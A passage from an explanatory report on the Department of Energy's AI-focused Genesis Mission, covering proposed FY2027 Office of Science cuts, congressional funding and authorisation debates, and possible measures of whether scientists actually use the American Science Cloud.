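| Biology and environment | 854 | 396 | −54% |
| Whole Office of Science | 8,250 | 7,139 | −13% |

Computing, which includes AmSC, would take the smallest cut of these programmes. At the June hearing, Wright defended the cut to biology and environment as moving money to "where it will make the most impact", and gave better hurricane forecasts from Genesis as an example. He also said at that hearing that Genesis takes no money from other programmes, which is hard to reconcile with this defence.

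These cuts are only proposals, and Congress has resisted them so far. The House Appropriations Committee supported Genesis and gave the Office of Science $8.525 billion, $125 million more than its 2026 programme level. Its bill would give biology and environment $800 million, about twice the request, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). A year earlier, the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by 7%, but Congress kept its budget almost level.

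On the evidence so far, Genesis has made grants harder to win within a flat budget but has not caused the deep cuts that the 2027 request would bring. An account of which programmes paid for each Genesis award would show how much money each programme lost.

Many people worried about the budget do not oppose the mission. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), which lobbies for the Office of Science, supported up to $5 billion extra for Genesis and other new technologies once the office's core needs were met. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden White House, similarly wanted the government to treat Genesis as one part of its research spending, not a substitute for the rest.

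### Gil's requests to Congress

In June, Gil told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*) that Congress needed to appropriate more money for research and pass a bipartisan law to give Genesis a permanent basis. He said he was discussing it with members of both chambers. In November, he told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

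The two requests address different risks. A law authorising Genesis would make it harder for a later president to end the mission by revoking the order, and it could set goals, reporting rules and limits on data use. But Congress normally authorises a programme in one law and pays for it in another, so Genesis could have a permanent legal basis and still be short of money. More money without a law would leave the mission dependent on each year's budget and on the next president's interest in it.

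The House committee supported the Genesis Mission but asked for more detail on its costs and the infrastructure it needs, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists. At the June hearing, Democrats cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, that DOE had shifted money between programmes. That finding concerned clean energy in 2025, not Genesis.

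### How to tell whether anyone is using it

In December 2025, Gil told Congress that he would judge the mission by its computing capacity, the size and readiness of its datasets, how well its models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. Wright later suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether the country could get $2 trillion worth of research for $1 trillion. There is no agreed way to measure the value of a year's research, so Gil's measures are much easier to check.

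His fourth measure, adoption, is the most relevant to AmSC. Gil's figures in 2026 mostly measured interest, with more than 5,000 proposals by June and a consortium that grew from about 40 organisations in July to around 70 in November. An organisation can join the consortium without running a job on AmSC.

The executive order requires DOE to report annually to the president on the platform's status and users, with the first report due by 24 November 2026. AmSC's gateway dashboard already provides some of the necessary figures by showing each project's requests and usage. A monthly count of active projects, along with the share that return after their first month, would be a better measure of adoption than the number of awards.
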